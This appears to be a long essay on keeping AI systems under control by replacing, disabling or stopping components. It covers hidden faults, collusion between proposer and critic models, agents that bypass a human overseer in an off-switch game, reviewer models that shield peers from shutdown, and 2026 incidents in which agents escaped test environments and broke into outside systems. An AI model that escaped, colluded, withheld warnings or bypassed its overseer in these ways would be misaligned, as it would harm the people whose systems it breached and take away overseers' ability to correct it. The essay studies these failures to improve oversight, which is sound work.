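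Some of this agreement may come from faulty test questions, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists as a possible cause along with shared misconceptions and biases in the training data. Most of these studies measure errors of fact or judgement, so they provide little evidence about whether independent models share bad aims. Anthropic's 2025 replacement tests give a more direct reason for concern, because they found misconduct in every developer's models.

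Shared errors also weaken the reviewer in the engineer's team. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking another's answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it would have made too. The effect was especially strong between models from the same provider. If the coding agent and the reviewer both rate an outdated encryption method as safe, a replacement coding agent that makes the same error will produce the same flaw and get the same favourable review.

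### Choosing among candidates with hidden faults

Replacement might still help by removing bad components, as it can with bad officials, but when the components are opaque, the overseer can remove only those whose faults she can detect.

Suppose a firm has 100 candidate models for the role of coding agent. Of these, 70 are sound, 20 have faults that the firm's tests reveal, and 10 have faults that the tests miss. A model picked at random would have a 30 per cent chance of being faulty. If the firm tests all the models and removes the 20 with detected faults, 10 of the remaining 80 are faulty, or 12.5 per cent.

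The screening has cut the risk by more than half, but all the remaining faults are hidden, up from a third before. The engineer picks one of the 80 models, grows uneasy about it and replaces it with another. If her unease has nothing to do with whether the model is faulty, the replacement also has a 12.5 per cent chance of a hidden fault, as does any later one chosen the same way. All the models have passed the same tests, so she learns nothing more by repeating them. If she discovers a hidden fault because the agent has done some damage, she can exclude that model, but the chance for the next one only falls to 9/79, or about 11.4 per cent.

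A new test would help if it detected what the old ones miss. Suppose it catches 6 of the 10 hidden faults and wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 sound models. The firm then has 67 candidates, of which 4, or about 6 per cent, are faulty. It is hard to know whether the test works, because nobody has a list of the hidden faults to check it against. Researchers usually test their tools on implanted faults, like the hidden objective that Marks and colleagues set their teams to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also uses this method, but notes that results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that success may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

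Switching to another developer's model helps to the extent that its faults are independent of the first developer's. Suppose the engineer has just dismissed a model for a hidden fault, and 12.5 per cent of another developer's screened models also have a hidden fault. If the two developers' faults are unrelated, her next choice has a 12.5 per cent chance of being faulty. If half of the first developer's hidden faults also appear in the second developer's model, the chance is at least 50 per cent. The studies of correlated errors do not measure how often models share faults that lead to serious misconduct, but given their results, it is unsafe to assume that this never happens.

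Diagnosing the cause can do more than either. He and colleagues measured the effect of the hints by asking each question with and without one. The engineer could likewise run copies of the agent on the same job, with and without the test that fails because of a password check. If only the copies that face the failing test delete the check, she has found a trigger, even though she still cannot read the weights. She can then stop the agent from editing those files, have the developer retrain it on such cases, and test every other candidate for the same fault, which she can now detect.

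### What replacement costs

Replacing a component also disrupts whatever depends on it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied how open-source projects replaced models that developers had withdrawn. In a keyword search, 41 per cent of the recorded code changes mentioned something breaking. The rate was 48 per cent for changes made after the old model had shut down and 29 per cent for those made earlier. Among the migrations that human coders checked, 8 per cent had failed silently. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its software defaulted to that answer when the missing model caused an error.

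Users can become dependent too, as OpenAI found in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI had the technical and legal power to remove the model, but its customers could punish it for doing so, much as Congress and the public can punish a president for dismissing an official.

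Some users objected for practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. It describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, then lost the benefit of that effort without warning. In 402 of the posts, a little over a quarter, people expressed emotional attachment to the model, and in 93 they expressed both attachment and dependence on it for work. People who post in a protest are not typical users, but their protest was enough to change the company's decision.

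Users' attachment to a model can also protect a trait that an overseer might want to remove. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 caused a backlash because the model flattered people excessively. A few months later, other users asked for GPT-4o back, partly because they missed its warmth. If a company replaces a flattering model with a more candid one, some customers may see the change as a defect.

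OpenAI tried again in January 2026, announcing that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to make its newer models warmer and their personalities more adjustable. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API. The company had the same power over the model as in August, but far fewer people now depended on it and the replacement suited more of them.

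### Copying, testing and rolling back

Someone who trusts removal as a means of control could fairly reply that software is easier to replace than this account suggests. An engineer can come close to trying several replacements on the same work, choosing the best, and restoring the old agent if the choice turns out badly, which a president replacing an official cannot do. She can give the old and new agents the same thousand tasks, compare their results line by line, and let the new agent's code reach customers only after it has done well.

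A known earlier version is often a safe fallback because it has a record in the actual job. If the old agent completed 100,000 real tasks without a serious failure, and the firm would have noticed one, the rule of three puts its failure rate on such work below about 3 in 100,000. No new candidate has evidence that good. If the fault first appeared in the new version, going back also removes it from future work, even if no one understands it. The engineer can also use both versions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* gives preliminary support to using the new version by default and the old one for cases where the new one is likely to do worse.

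This reply is right about many everyday failures, and it is a good reason to keep the old version available. The reply works less well for a fault that both versions share, because the old version's record covers only the situations it met. Restoring the old version can also do harm. Suppose an upgrade fixes 12 per cent of cases and breaks 5 per cent. Reversing it repairs the 5 per cent but breaks the 12 per cent again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge search results, found that returning to an older model after a successful upgrade could break many more cases than the upgrade had.

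Rolling back also requires that the earlier version still be available. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of GPT-4o's later version, so customers who had built their work around it had no fixed copy to return to. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, which keeps a return possible but does not oblige the company to offer one. A firm that rents its components can go back only to versions the developer still sells, unlike a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, which can keep the old files and go back at any time.

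## Modular architectures and removing one part of a system

Keeping the old files lets a firm swap one model for another, but the swap is simple only if the rest of the system can carry on as before. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained when this is possible. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the group he is working on. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time a part is added, Hora finishes about 90 per cent of the groups he starts, while Tempus finishes about four watches in every 100,000 attempts.

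Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between the parts are weak, though not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer one the parts affect each other only through their overall condition. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every minute, and the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1 per cent a minute, then after ten minutes the first difference has almost disappeared and 90 per cent of the second remains. Someone who wants to predict a room's temperature needs the average temperature next door, but not the temperature of each cubicle there.

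If a team of AI components were nearly decomposable, an engineer could roughly predict the effects of removing one. The others would be unaffected at first, and later effects would reach them only through a few channels that she could monitor. The components could also be more opaque, since she would need to know what each one passes to the others but not how it produces that output.

### Services and open agencies

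Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, made the best-known proposal for building advanced AI from separate parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that writers on very capable AI usually picture a single mind pursuing its own goals. He starts instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform. Research and development itself consists of tasks that AI can gradually automate. The result would be what he calls comprehensive AI services, a growing range of systems that includes services for developing new services. According to his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Some of the services could be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

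Language models then proved far more general than the services most people would have imagined in 2019. In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admits that the technology had diverged from anything he anticipated, but maintains that his abstract model fits it quite well. His 2023 proposal, *The Open Agency Model*, relies less on narrow systems and more on separate roles. Several models propose plans for a goal set by people. Other models criticise the plans, people choose one with the critics' help, and task-oriented agents carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. Further models monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

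Removing a component has different effects in each role:

| Role | What it does | What the overseer loses by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Writes one of several plans | One option among many |
| Critic | Looks for faults in the plans | A chance to catch a bad plan |
| Actor | Carries out one limited step | Progress on that step until another agent takes over |
| Monitor | Compares the results with the plan | A warning that the plan is failing |

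The engineer can drop a proposer and lose almost nothing, because people discard most plans anyway. She can also reject a plan before anything happens, which gives her something close to Lawson's veto. Dropping a critic or a monitor is riskier, because it leaves the other components less supervised.

Drexler claims that this arrangement makes opacity less of a problem. In a single agent, the plan may exist only as activity inside the network, where nobody can read it. In an open agency, the proposer must write the plan down so that other components can carry it out, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. When a proposer suggests moving the log-in module to a new encryption library, the engineer needs to know what the change would do, and she can ask critics that had no part in proposing it. She does not need to know why the proposer suggested it.

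This is a real gain, but it only shifts the engineer's uncertainty from one agent's reasons to whether the critics would notice a bad plan and report it. Drexler cautions that a plan readable by another component may not be readable by a person. The steps of a plan can also be clear when its effects are not. If the new library has a flaw that the proposer's training data covered and the critics' did not, the instruction "install the new library" is readable, but nobody will question it.

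### One part with all the ability

Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, doubts that dividing the work among separate services removes the hard part of giving an AI the right aims. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he addresses an imaginary Drexler, warning that he may be misstating the real one's view. He argues that either the services are too limited to do anything important, or one of them is general enough that the whole problem remains. He also expects undivided systems to advance faster and cause a catastrophe before people with limited services could prevent it.

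Drexler accepts the second half of the dilemma in his 2023 model. He stresses that dividing labour does not mean dividing competence, and that large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. A proposer may therefore be as capable as Soares fears. It is limited because it can only propose a plan, while other systems examine the plan and still others carry it out.

Whether that is enough depends on the difference in ability between the proposer and its critics. If the critics can understand the plan, the proposer's bad aims do little harm. If the proposer can write plans whose dangers no critic recognises, Soares's objection stands, and the engineer's power to drop the proposer is useless because she never learns that she should use it. Soares is right that a modular architecture does not make its most capable part safe, but a part with no direct access to files or customers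 has fewer ways to do damage than a single agent with the same weights and full access to the system.

### Competition and speed

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour AI systems that act over those that only advise. His first reason is that once a machine does its share of a job quickly, the human share limits the overall speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make a decision, better software can't more than double the firm's speed.

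Suppose the log-in module takes ten hours, nine for the agents' work and one for the engineer's choice among plans. If the agents become 20 times faster, their work takes 27 minutes and the whole job takes 1 hour 27 minutes. The engineer's choice now takes more than two-thirds of the time, so a manager looking for savings will see that the most time can be saved there. Gwern adds that people who rarely correct a machine lose the skill to do so, until their checks cause more errors than they prevent.

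His second reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will usually learn more than one that can only use what it is given. In Drexler's division of roles, a proposer that may run the tests before it suggests a change will write better proposals than one that can only read the code. But running the tests is already a kind of action, so each such permission makes proposing harder to separate from acting.

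Drexler concedes that a single agent may be efficient and cause no problems in narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving a car. His model is meant for long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Firms already separate planning from auditing in such projects, for reasons unrelated to AI. Spending an hour on a choice adds little delay if construction takes a year. Much of the work of criticizing plans can also be automated, so a modular system doesn't have to wait for a person at every stage.

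Gwern and Drexler were both partly right. Developers now sell agents, as Gwern expected, and organise them into teams with separate leads, workers and reviewers. But the agents in these teams are often less independent of each other than Drexler wanted. With Anthropic's default settings, for instance, the proposer and its critic would have the same weights.

### Collusion between parts

Critics protect the engineer only if they report what they find. If a proposer and its critics shared bad aims, they could pass harmful plans between themselves while everything appeared to be in order. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that overseers can readily create conditions that make collusion a losing strategy even for highly capable and entirely selfish systems, at least when those systems only answer questions. Collusion requires all the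 participants to cooperate, and it becomes harder to establish as they become more numerous and more varied.

Suppose a proposer hides a harmful step in a plan, and ten critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none exposes it is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 per cent, so no critic has to be very trustworthy. But if all ten run on the same weights and always decide alike, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as with one critic. The same is true if honest critics all overlook the same faults, as models from different developers often do.

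Sceptics of Drexler's answer argue that sufficiently capable systems might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. This is easiest for copies of one model and hardest for systems with different training and information and no shared history. The engineer can create some of these differences by using several developers and preventing the AI critics from communicating, but she cannot confirm that the differences are large enough, because that would require comparing the aims of opaque components.

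One reader of *The Open Agency Model* raised a subtler problem that doesn't require collusion. Even if every part of a system is mostly well behaved, competition for larger budgets may push all the parts towards whatever wins budgets. Another reader answered that deception leaves a record, and that people will stop using any model they catch deceiving them. This answer relies on the threat of removal, so it has the weaknesses already described.

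### Disabling parts of a network

A more ambitious overseer might hope to keep the coding agent and remove only the part of its network that makes it delete password checks. This would require the network itself to be nearly decomposable.

Researchers study the effect of removing one part of a network by ablation, which means switching the part off, or replacing its output with an average, and seeing what changes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated single layers of a language model as it completed factual statements. When they disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later one often did part of its work. Some late layers that normally suppressed the most likely answer also suppressed it less. The model had not been trained with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training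 and might have taught it to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads, which are smaller units within a layer. The repair seldom restored the whole effect, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot. It happened partly because networks rescale their internal signals before producing an answer, so removing one contribution strengthens the others. This rescaling alone could make up as much as 30 per cent of the loss, and it does not require any part of the network to detect the damage or try to undo it.

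Further training can undo a removal more thoroughly. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted neurons associated with particular concepts and then retrained the models. Performance soon returned because other neurons that already handled similar concepts took over the deleted neurons' function.

Developers can train a network so that its parts are easier to separate. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) arranged for examples on a chosen subject to change only a reserved set of weights, which they later deleted. They used this to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget. The experiment used small models, and the researchers knew beforehand what they wanted to remove, so developers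 could not use this method for faults they had not anticipated.

For the engineer, these results make replacing the whole model a safer choice than altering its parts. They also mean that if she disables one part of her team to test its importance and little changes, the part may be unimportant, or another may have taken over its work.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Agents that have defined roles and exchange messages people can read are far easier to separate than the layers of a neural network. But the argument that removing an agent gives control also assumes that a single agent caused the failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that many accidents arise from interactions among parts that all work as designed.

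One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. Investigators concluded that it probably crashed because its software shut down the landing engines too early. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs could produce a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which the software treated as proof that the craft had touched down. The legs unfolded correctly and the software followed its requirements, but the designers of one had not told the designers of the other what they needed to know.

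Leveson's approach, like Chin and colleagues' account of control, relies on loops in which a controller senses what is happening and intervenes. Accidents happen when these loops fail to keep the whole system within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this to AI and emphasise that a system might produce a hazard even if every AI in it operates exactly as it was trained to. They look for faults in the controller's rules, its model of the process, its sensors and its means of acting. They cover only a simple loop and leave systems with several AI agents for later work.

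The same thing could happen in the engineer's team. Suppose the coding agent removes the password check from the log-in module because, according to the manual, another service performs it. The agent responsible for that service drops its own check because its instructions are to avoid repeating anything the log-in module does. Both agents followed their instructions, using information that had been correct an hour earlier, and now nothing checks passwords. If the engineer replaces either agent, the new one may do the same. The engineer can fix the problem without removing either agent by setting a rule about who owns the check.

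Even when a component is at fault, the engineer has to find it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that relying on an off switch assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These conditions often hold for one model on known machines. They are harder to meet when several components contribute to the activity, because stopping one component stops the activity only if the others depend on it.

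Removing one agent at a time can mislead, just as ablation does inside a network. Suppose either of two agents is enough to keep a bad setting in place, because each restores it from the other's notes. An engineer who stops the first agent, restarts it, and then stops the second will see the setting remain both times, and might conclude that neither is responsible. She has to stop both at once to find the cause. Five agents form only ten pairs to test, but 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

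Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can halt activity on a warning sign alone, without waiting for an explanation. If stopping the whole team is acceptable, the engineer doesn't have to know which agent was responsible. This works, but it gives up the advantage that modularity was supposed to provide. Their analysis is conceptual, so it does not show how often real systems are this hard to untangle. A record of which agent changed what, and why it was allowed to, would make many cases easier.

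### The multi-agent off-switch game

Agents can also affect each other's willingness to be stopped. In the original off-switch game, a single machine that is unsure what a human wants has a reason to let the human decide whether to switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether machines that would each defer when alone still defer when they are together.

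Their game has two agents and one human overseer. Each agent can act without permission, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The human knows what every outcome is worth but makes random mistakes, as in the original game. All three receive the same payoff, so their interests don't conflict, but the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be.

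Agrawal and colleagues first derive an exact rule for an agent on its own. Suppose its belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β again measures how erratic the human is. The agent prefers to wait, or is at least indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent therefore defers over a wider range of μ when it is more uncertain, and over a narrower range when the human is more erratic. When σ² and β both equal 1, the agent defers if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if μ is above that range and switches itself off if μ is below it.

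Their main example is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and a marketing manager who can stop both. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent would defer to the manager if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, however, they share one budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The agents then expect these payoffs, with the first agent's expectation given first:

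| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, they expect 0.39 and 0.40. But agent 1 can get 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking. Once it does, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 then still prefers acting, at −0.10, to waiting, at −0.18. Switching off is worse for either agent in all these cases. The only stable pair of pure strategies is for both to bypass the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent believes would lose money.

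The rule for a single agent explains the change. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's decision makes a difference of 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns' values. Under agent 1's beliefs, this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is well above the limit for waiting, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.16. Because the agents share a budget, agent 1 is much less uncertain about the effect of its own choice, so the manager's judgement is worth less to it.

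Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values of the actions add up, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, however many there are. Any interaction between the actions removes this guarantee. For example, if running both actions is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent with a mean of 0.4 that expects the other to act behaves as though its mean were 0.55, and stops deferring.

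The guarantee is fragile, but not every small interaction is dangerous. A bonus of 0.01 instead of 0.15 would push only agents with a mean between 0.49 and 0.5 over the limit. Most deferential agents should therefore stay deferential in a nearly decomposable system, where actions have nearly separate values. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems to be approximately additive for this reason. A better overseer would also help. If the manager always picked the best available outcome, waiting would never be worse than acting, whatever the other agent did.

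Unlike in the original game, an agent's deference here can depend on which other agents are running. The engineer could test the coding agent alone, find that it always asks, and then see it stop asking after she adds a second agent that shares its computing budget. The coding agent would have learned nothing new, unlike the self-driving cars that learned from each other's interruptions. Removing the second agent might make the coding agent ask again, even though the second agent had done nothing wrong.

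The model leaves out much of what a real team has, including a coordinator, turn-taking and messages between agents. Agrawal and colleagues say that adding any of these could make the problem better or worse. The result also concerns what agents prefer. If a program outside the agents refuses to launch any campaign without the manager's approval, they can't act on a preference for bypassing her.

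### Models that oversee other models

People cannot read every message in a system with many components, so developers give much of the monitoring to other models, such as the engineer's reviewer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2026 that some models judging or managing another model acted to protect it from shutdown without being told to.

The models may have been imitating stories or misapplying a general habit of avoiding harm, rather than acting out of loyalty. Whatever the reason, the engineer's power to remove a component is only as useful as the warnings that reach her. In the password example, where using the switch added 4c − 6f, suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of bad changes and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good ones. The switch then adds 2.6 per change. If the reviewer withholds half of its justified warnings, the figure falls to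 1.

She can reduce the risk by asking the reviewer only whether a change is safe, without telling it what will happen to the agent that wrote the change. She can also use a reviewer from another developer and occasionally plant a known fault to see whether the reviewer reports it. The decision to remove a component should rest with her or with a fixed rule in ordinary software. If the coordinator has that power instead, she must be able to remove the coordinator without its help.

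## What remains after a component is stopped

If the engineer stops the coordinator and all its agents, they can't change anything more, but the code they merged is still running and the emails they sent have reached customers. Stopping the agents doesn't undo these effects, just as a dismissed official's order stays in force until somebody reverses it.

Some effects are easier to undo than others. The engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup in seconds, but correcting a thousand customer records may take her team a week. If an agent has posted a list of passwords on a public website, she can change the passwords, but she cannot make anyone forget or delete the list. How much she can undo depends on what the agents could reach and how long they kept working after things went wrong.

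### Detection, decision and execution

The time before a stop has three parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful action until somebody recognises a problem. Decision lasts from then until somebody with the authority to stop the component orders it. Execution lasts from the order until the last process ends. If a component takes r actions a minute, and a share u of them cannot be reversed, the number of irreversible actions is

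u × r × (T<sub>detection</sub> + T<sub>decision</sub> + T<sub>execution</sub>).

If the coding agent takes 50 actions a minute and the delays are 6, 3 and 1 minutes, it takes 500 actions before it stops. If 2 per cent of them cannot be reversed, 10 remain even if the shutdown works perfectly. Undoing the other 490 would take about 41 hours at five minutes each.

A faster stop key would help the engineer least. An instant one would leave 9 irreversible actions instead of 10, whereas halving the detection time would leave 7. A limit set in advance could help more than either. If the software suspends the agent after every 100 actions until somebody approves the next batch, only about 2 irreversible actions get through before the first check, however slow the engineer is.

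The calculation assumes that irreversible actions are spread evenly over time. If the agent's first action is to delete the only backup, no stop will be quick enough, so the engineer has to prevent the deletion by withholding permission.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost a large sum through a fault in ordinary software, a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old, disused function. When trading opened, that server kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold.

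*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, says that 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had a chance to prevent this, because its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error in the hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody had designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

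The router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. They attempted a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to an earlier version is often a safe fallback, but here it spread the fault by activating the old function on those servers too.

Knight's problem was lack of time, not opacity, since its programmers could read every line of the software. They could have disconnected the router without finding the cause, but that would also have held up genuine orders, so somebody had to judge when it was worth doing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Another part of the firm had an automatic shutdown for certain trading strategies that exceeded their limits.

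When the orders stopped, Knight held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The errors had also moved prices, so some other investors had paid too much or sold for too little. A group of investors rescued Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

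### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of these dates, with times in UTC:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
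| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised communication and internet access by agents |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to one of the tests, and those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a service that the agents had compromised offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
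| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family, which it had found later |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had an alert and the power to act on it. Stopping the test that day might not have been enough by itself, because the company could have restarted it later with the same weaknesses. Something similar happened after OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service and closed the gaps it had found. Agents in the new tests were back on the internet by 8 July.

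The alert on 19 July came too late to protect Hugging Face, and staff took more than five and a half hours after it to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents gained further control over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A single agent working at the imaginary coding agent's rate of 50 actions a minute would have taken about 16,700 actions. The weights could still run elsewhere after the tests ended, and OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down every version.

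Stopping the agents could not recover what they had taken. They had downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code and obtained credentials for several of its internal services. A company can replace stolen credentials, but to make copied code private again, it has to trust whoever has the copies to delete them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened.

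Earlier agents also left material behind inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of it and used it to regain access the earlier agents had held. An overseer who replaces a component without cleaning up after it may therefore give the replacement the means to repeat the damage.

Neither company had both the information and the power it needed. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could block the agents from its own systems but could not shut them down. OpenAI had that power but did not connect the agents with the attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

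OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its incident leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' communications in early July. OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alarm at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood.

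### The Medicare portal

In another case, nobody stopped the AI agent because nobody noticed anything in time. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

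OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. Nearly eight weeks had passed, so there was almost certainly nothing left to stop. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

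OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. But the weakness in the portal did not depend on the agent. For nearly 12 weeks after the access, OpenAI did not warn Services Australia that the portal needed repair, and anyone else who found the weakness might have used it.

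Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. For the people affected, being told quickly can matter more than how quickly the component is stopped, because they have to repair whatever it has damaged or exposed.

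### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI also stopped work successfully in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August.

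The second pause came after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It had its own agents attack the research environment, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

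These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop valuable work and use the time to make it safer. They were easier than many stops would be because the work was internal, so OpenAI did not have to take a product away from customers, as it did with GPT-4o. Still, OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

The first pause did not prevent the September incident, though monitoring added in the meantime helped OpenAI catch it early. Neither pause could undo what agents had already done. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including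 one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

OpenAI has since shortened the last of the three delays with a system called Control Room, which can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The software that runs a model checks for permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, and rejects the request if somebody has stopped the task. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models can't run until it recovers. This is safer than a stop button that has to work at the critical moment, because the model stops whenever permission is missing.

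At 50 actions a minute, a component could take about 29 actions in 35 seconds, and 900 in the 18 minutes before a person began reviewing the September alert. Carrying out stops faster would therefore gain little compared with faster detection. OpenAI also lets the monitoring model order a stop itself, which removes the wait for a human decision. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the monitor is right, because each false alarm now halts work before anyone has reviewed the alarm.

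### Who can decide to stop

Knight's technicians and OpenAI's on-call staff worked for firms that had the means to stop their systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control that help explain why this was not enough. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. Institutional control depends on technical control, which can exist without it.

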